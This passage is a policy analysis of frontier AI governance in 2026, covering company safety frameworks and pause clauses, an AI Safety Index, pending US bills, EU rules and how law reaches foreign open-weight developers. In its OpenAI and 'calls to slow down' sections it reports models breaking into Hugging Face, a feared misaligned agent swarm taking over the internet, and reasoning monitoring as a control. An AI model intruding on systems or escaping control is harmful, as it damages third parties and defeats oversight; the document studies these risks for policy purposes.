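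The revision also changed Anthropic's default when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances.

Two of those circumstances could require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay as long as necessary while it keeps its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same case. Anthropic must then match those competitors'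 overall level of protection.

New entrants make both conditions harder to meet. A fast follower shortens the period in which Anthropic is clearly alone, and a single secretive or careless competitor is enough to defeat the second condition. Suppose that each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving strong evidence that it is careful. With n competitors, the chance that all of them do is

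0.8^n,

or 51 per cent for three and 17 per cent for eight. The 80 per cent is invented and probably generous.

Anthropic can be more careful than the text requires. Since April it has said explicitly that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and it promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken a promise to consider a pause.

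### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts in AI and governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

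| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
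| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade may not have fallen, since the institute's text gives it a C+ for the same score. Small changes between editions mean little because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too wide for those additions to explain. The failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, so the division between careful and careless developers does not follow national borders.

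According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some made their commitments depend on competitors. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The order of events makes that charge only partly convincing. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses about competitors about a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite can't have prompted them. Anthropic's wider clause of October 2024 came before theirs and may have served as a model, although nobody has shown that it did.

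Mistral complained to Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That objection is fair for some indicators, such as those on whether a provider stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework. DeepSeek had none either when the institute graded it, but its December policy shows that an open-weight developer can write one.

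Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its fears. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities, such as those that give a company credit for answering its survey or for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. The finding about pauses depends less on the choice of indicators, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks.

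### OpenAI's precautions in August

The Index stopped collecting evidence seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's response is evidence against a simple story of decline. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some of its frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

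OpenAI also extended its monitoring of what models write while they reason. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power, a substantial burden for a company that is already short of it and has rivals close behind.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model the company had placed there. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that this required stronger safeguards. The week before, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 with safeguards that were easy to get around. OpenAI could have cited that careless release as an excuse for relaxing the rules on Astra, but it would have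 been a poor one because GLM-5.3 was the weaker model.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI did so in the same month it disclosed the worst safety failure in its history.

### Calls to slow down

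Company heads had begun to talk about slowing down before the incident. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None offered to pause first or specified what should start or end a pause.

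In September Amodei argued that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

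Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that worry researchers now. Current models do show them, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training.

The other company heads agreed more readily to inspection than to a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators, and six executives signed the White House accord at the end of the month. None of the accord's four layers of control limits how fast a company may advance. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was one of the six, and his company had also signed July's letter on open weights. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales even if every developer agreed to it.

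### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic then slowed part of its own work without waiting for the others. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

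The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed these steps but doubted that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by much. The median postponement in its model is only two to three days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Two to three days is about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. Lifland's main explanation is that Anthropic did not stop its research. While the training run waits, staff and existing models can keep finding better methods that the run can use when it starts, so Anthropic loses less than the full delay.

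The waiting period has a larger effect in the group's model because it interrupts the process that worries Amodei. Each new AI model has to wait before it can help build the next one.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
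| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume much more than Anthropic has promised. The second row represents the rule Amodei wants legislation to impose. The estimates also depend on how quickly AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has observed for long. Lifland's group favours a much slower approach than Amodei's, with an early pause in AI research followed by an attempt at an international deal, so it has some reason to find six weeks inadequate.

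The estimate measures only one possible benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems and improve its training methods, the next model could be safer even if it arrives almost as soon. The delay may also set Anthropic back more than it slows the field. Six weeks is between a fifth and a third of the lead that closed models have had over open-weight ones in hacking. OpenAI's best model tied with Anthropic's in October, so the delay could decide which company has the best model that spring. The optimists said that a leading developer would sometimes accept such a setback without an agreement, as Anthropic did here.

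### Where the pressure came from

The companies' own explanations identify some causes and leave others uncertain.

| Change | Reason the company gave | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its competitor clause, October 2024 | Its own addition to the risk would be small if others had no safeguards | Which competitors it had in mind |
| Google DeepMind adds a clause, February 2025 | No detailed reason | Whether DeepSeek's R1, released weeks earlier, played any part |
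| OpenAI adds a clause, April 2025 | A careless rival would limit how far OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk | Whether it feared an American, Chinese or open-weight rival |
| Anthropic drops its implied pause, February 2026 | Competition, politics, ambiguous tests and requirements too hard to meet alone | How much each reason counted |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Whether it also hoped to prevent regulation |
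| Anthropic delays a training run, November 2026 | More time for security and alignment | Whether it would have waited longer without close rivals |

The dates don't make a strong case that Chinese entrants prompted these clauses. Anthropic widened its clause three months before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Google DeepMind published its clause soon after R1, though a company that large may well have drafted it earlier. OpenAI published its clause three months after R1, so R1 could have influenced it, but the timing doesn't show that it did. None of the three clauses names a country or a company.

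The effect of open releases on developers' rules is easier to see. Microsoft's framework compares a new model with "currently available open-weights models", and Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording refers to publicly available models with weaker security. An open release can therefore lower a closed developer's requirements. The companies' reasoning is most defensible here, because nobody can recall the open model.

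Pressure to abandon the pause more likely came to Anthropic from American rivals than from Chinese ones. The best Chinese model that CAISI tested that spring was about eight months behind the frontier, so a company that stopped for three months would have lost ground to OpenAI and Google long before DeepSeek caught up. But Amodei also fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI first, and a long pause would make that more likely. Anthropic has not published anything that shows how it weighed the two concerns.

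Anthropic says politics also mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of competition. A company can more easily risk a demanding promise if it expects a law to bind its rivals before the promise falls due. When such a law came to seem less likely, the same rivals became a bigger problem.

New evidence about risk had different effects at different times. In February, uncertain results from biology tests helped persuade Anthropic that its thresholds could not support a pause. By August, OpenAI had become more cautious after a break-in and early signs that its next model might reach the company's highest danger level, even though its competitors were stronger than ever. Clear evidence of danger in a company's own systems seems to have made the incumbents more cautious more reliably than promises made years in advance, but this comparison rests on only two companies in one autumn.

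New entrants and open weights have probably added to the pressure, but it would exist without them. Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own would apply even if OpenAI were its only competitor. Persuading DeepSeek and Mistral to join a common programme would not end that rivalry, and would not by itself bring back the pledge to pause.

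## How far law can bind the developers who stay outside

If a voluntary programme can't persuade a rival to join, a government could order the rival to follow the same rules. In the invented numbers used earlier, a developer that stays outside saves the 10 that restraint costs each member. A law that made every developer spend the 10 would remove that saving, and members would no longer lose customers to companies that skipped the precautions. This argument for a legal minimum depends on whether the law requires the expensive precautions or only the cheap ones, and on whether outsiders expect to pay the penalty for breaking it.

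### The laws that exist

After California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, state legislators proposed milder bills that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, shifted away from liability and towards transparency. Two became law. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

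| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
| Open weights | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
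| Foreign developer with no local office | Covered on paper | Covered on paper | Must appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model is open and below the systemic-risk level |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The computing thresholds may miss the entrants that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with too little computing power to reach the European threshold, and with about a seventeenth of the amount set by the American threshold. Even GPT-5 would probably fall below the American threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough, but the two states cannot designate individual models this way.

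Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that thresholds written before reasoning models existed missed some reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices. That would solve the problem for OpenAI, which is clearly a frontier developer, but someone would still have to decide when a newcomer becomes one.

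The state laws also mostly require cheap precautions. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it decides how cautious the framework is. If these duties account for $2 of every $10 that a voluntary member spends on precautions, an outsider that obeys the law still saves $8. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published frameworks. That consensus may have emerged because companies can accept such a rule without changing much.

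Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause mass harm in a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this summer's federal draft lacked the single-incident limit. The states' definition fits a dramatic accident better than the gradual misuse of open weights. Thousands of separate frauds committed with copies of one model wouldn't qualify, however large the total loss.

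California's penalty is small too, at about 0.02 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. A company might mind the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine. The European penalty is large enough to influence a company that sells in Europe, since a developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

### Signing the European Code, or not

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with a compulsory law. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Among the newer or smaller developers, Mistral and Cohere signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

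Refusing to sign doesn't free a company from the Act. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must still test it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A non-signatory has to show in some other way that it does these things, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

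This is closer to a working club than anything the American government has built. Only members get an easier route to compliance, but the underlying duties also bind outsiders. That benefit matters only to a company that fears the Commission, though, and a developer with no European staff, customers or bank account has little reason to.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

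| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised in November | Introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

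The July version of FRONTIER, which gives the clearest details, would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers internal use as well as release (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Coverage would depend on thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which the regulator could raise. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, generally for up to 90 days at a time. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and other violations up to $1 million each.

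MONITOR, which Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, is a licensing system for overseeing "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. SAFE, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises civil penalties but does not state amounts.

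None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called its predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. A federal minimum leaves California free to set stricter rules, and the state may do so. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposes emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a stronger successor by itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the next governor has promised to work on the proposals from January.

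Hashim and colleagues regard delay as SAFE's biggest problem. The power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so they could match today's closed models in less than half that 18-month wait. Congress can draft a bill faster than that. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, seven weeks passed between the discussion draft behind FRONTIER and the July bill. Meanwhile the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a deadline that the September accord lacked.

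The bills are vaguer about outsiders. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, applied in July to AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", which establishes Congress's authority but doesn't put a company in Beijing within reach of an American court. Neither the sponsors' announcement of SAFE nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills mentions open weights. An approval rule like MONITOR's could easily cover open weights, since publishing them is a kind of release. SAFE's evaluators would be harder to place at a company like DeepSeek, which is unlikely to let American officials work in its offices.

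An older Senate bill, S. 2938, shows how Congress could regulate open-source releases. Its text on Congress.wiki defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A developer that released one without joining the government's testing programme would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the definition covers only what the developer does, so an American company that hosted somebody else's weights would not be deploying them.

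### A Chinese model on an American server

Suppose a company in Beijing with no office abroad trains a model that is very good at hacking and posts the weights on Hugging Face. An American cloud company then hosts the model, a Californian insurer uses it to process claims, and a German software company builds it into a product.

California could try to treat the Beijing company as a frontier developer, if the model and the company's revenue were large enough. State officials might have trouble establishing the revenue, because a private foreign company need not publish its accounts. American courts generally want evidence that a foreign company has deliberately done business in the state. Selling API access to Californians would help show this, but uploading a model that anyone can download may not be enough. If California won, it would have to find assets to seize outside China, because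 Chinese courts are very unlikely to collect an American state's fine.

American officials could most easily fine the cloud company and the insurer, but SB 53 puts no duties on them because neither trained the model. The RAISE Act works in much the same way.

European law reaches a little further. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model's provider is the Beijing company, not Hugging Face. If the provider ignores the Act, the Commission can fine it and order the model off the European market. If the provider's terms clearly exclude Europe, the German company takes on the provider's duties when it sells its product. It would then have to evaluate a frontier model it didn't build, so it would probably choose another. Even when an absent developer can't be fined, this rule makes its model less attractive to customers that are subject to fines.

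The reach of the federal bills would depend largely on how Congress defined deployment. If the definition included hosting, an emergency order could get the model removed from the cloud company's servers within days, and a fine of $10 million a day would make refusal unlikely. If it included only the original release, the order would go to the developer, who would have no reason to obey it.

None of these measures would recall the weights. Like a ban on Chinese models, a successful order would stop most businesses from using the model but not a determined attacker. The law would reduce the business that members lose to outsiders, which makes the rules easier to keep, but it would do much less to restore the safety benefit the rules were meant to provide.

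The law would also affect developers unevenly. SAFE's liability rule would apply in full to an American company that publishes weights, such as Meta, because a court can seize its assets. A Chinese company publishing a similar model would face the same rule in theory. A legal minimum that binds only domestic open-weight developers could leave American businesses to choose between expensive closed models and untested foreign ones.

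### How a weak rule can lower safety

Lawmakers who can't reach a developer can instead regulate the companies that host or adapt its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this can go wrong.

The model has a regulator, a creator that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the creator brings the system to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

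In the simplest version, customers pay r for each unit of final safety, the creator's share of the revenue is δ, and the cost of safety work rises with the square of the effort. The creator's gain is

δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²,

and the specialist's is

(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)².

If r = 2, the split is even, and c₀ = c₁ = 1, each company receives 1 for every unit of final safety, whoever adds it. With no rule, each adds 0.5 units of safety, the point beyond which another unit would cost more than 1. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company gains 0.75.

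Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below its current level of 1. The creator can now do no safety work at all, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist still earns 0.09, so it still takes part. The creator receives 0.9 and spends nothing, which beats its old gain of 0.75, and the product's safety falls to 0.9. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 has the same effect.

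By contrast, if a stronger rule on both companies requires the creator to reach 1 and the finished product to reach 2, each spends 1 and receives 2.

| Rule | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist only, minimum 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Creator minimum 1, specialist minimum 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

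Both companies are better off under the strict rule, although neither would have invested so much by itself. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of what that work earns. The rule assures each that the other will invest too, which is what a voluntary agreement tries to do without a regulator. This example uses simple numbers and a fixed split of revenue, but Laufer and colleagues find backfiring across a wide range of settings. In their own example, with one creator and three specialists, a rule for specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

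A law that covered only American hosts and business users would resemble the rule for specialists alone, and a foreign developer could leave more of the safety work to those hosts and users. The model gives less cause for concern about open weights. In it, regulation backfires only if the creator was already investing in safety, which it does for a share of the revenue. A developer whose weights run on another company's servers usually gets no share, so δ is zero and the developer has no safety investment to cut. The warning applies better to closed developers that sell through other companies' products.

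The model also has only one creator, so it can't show what happens when a careless rival arrives. It assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is doubtful for precautions against rare catastrophes. The model gives lawmakers a good reason to cover developers as well as users wherever they can, but it can't be used to estimate how large the danger is.

### Insurance for the companies that can be reached

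Compulsory insurance has the same difficulty with outsiders. A mutual insurer owned by American developers would have no power over a company that sells nothing in the United States. A law could instead require businesses that use powerful models to carry insurance, and let insurers charge them more for using an untested model.

This would restore some of the reward for safety that free models erode. In the earlier example, a bank gained 65 from the better open-weight model, so a careful developer's assurances were worth only 5 to that developer. Suppose that insuring any untested model costs the bank 10. Its gain from the open model falls to 55, so it will pay the careful developer up to 45, which gives that developer a profit of 15. Without the assurances the developer would still lose the sale, so they are now worth 15. The open-weight developer could cancel the advantage by passing the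 same test, which the rule's designers would want.

Insurers can use past records to set premiums for common accidents, but no such records exist for an AI-assisted epidemic, and the loss could exceed anything an insurer could pay. Criminals also do not buy insurance. Insurance could therefore change which models respectable companies choose without preventing the worst misuse.

### Private regulators and a liability shield

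Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. As a reward for joining, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with their models. Several bodies could compete on cost and method, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering standards. Developers could stay out, but they would not have this protection in court.

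This kind of liability shield is a club benefit because courts could deny it to any developer without a certificate. It would be more valuable if Congress also increased developers' liability, as SAFE would. But it benefits only developers that expect to be sued. OpenAI would value it, but a Chinese company with no American assets already has most of that protection without a certificate.

Another problem is that open-weight developers often can't guarantee the safeguards that a private body might certify. Ball admits to having no clear answer to this. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change.

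FRONTIER and MONITOR adopt part of the idea by relying on independent verification organisations. In a collection of endorsements published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, argues that verifiers should compete and be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Ball is a fellow at Fathom, so his support for the approach is not independent of Freedman's. Competition could make verifiers faster and better, but it could also help a developer find a lenient one, particularly for risks so rare that a bad verifier might go undetected for years.

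### A safe harbour for tested open models

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a way to reduce demand for Chinese models. The leading American developers want antitrust protection so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The proposal would give them that protection if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

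The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models largely on price, and partly because American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. If an American model were as good and as cheap to run, a business could have both open weights and an outside safety test. Offering such a model seems a better way to win over ordinary customers than a ban. The antitrust protection could also ease one obstacle to safety cooperation.

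The incumbents would lose some of their own business. A free model from OpenAI competes with OpenAI's paid ones just as a free model from Moonshot does, and anyone could learn from the OpenAI model's weights without evading an account ban. A schedule also puts pressure on the evaluator to pass each model on time, so the evaluator would have to be able to fail one without ending the whole bargain.

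### What an agreement with China would add

Only China's government could stop the imaginary company before it uploaded its weights. American and European laws mostly take effect when the model reaches their markets, after the weights have been copied. An agreement between the United States and China on testing before release would therefore make it possible to stop the upload, which none of the bills can do.

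An agreement between the United States and China need not begin with trust. American testers can already examine published Chinese weights, so they could check afterwards whether a developer had tested its model honestly. China can't do the same for closed American models, especially those that companies use only internally. Chinese officials would have reason to object to an agreement that let only one side check, but so would American companies if they were asked to hand over their weights.

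A narrower agreement might avoid both objections. Each country could require its own developers to run the same tests of whether a model, open or closed, could help someone make biological weapons. The countries could share the methods and overall results, but not the models. They would still have to agree on which results should bar a developer from releasing a model, and each government would have to enforce that rule against companies it wants to see succeed. The precedent is modest, because when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, neither country was required to test anything.
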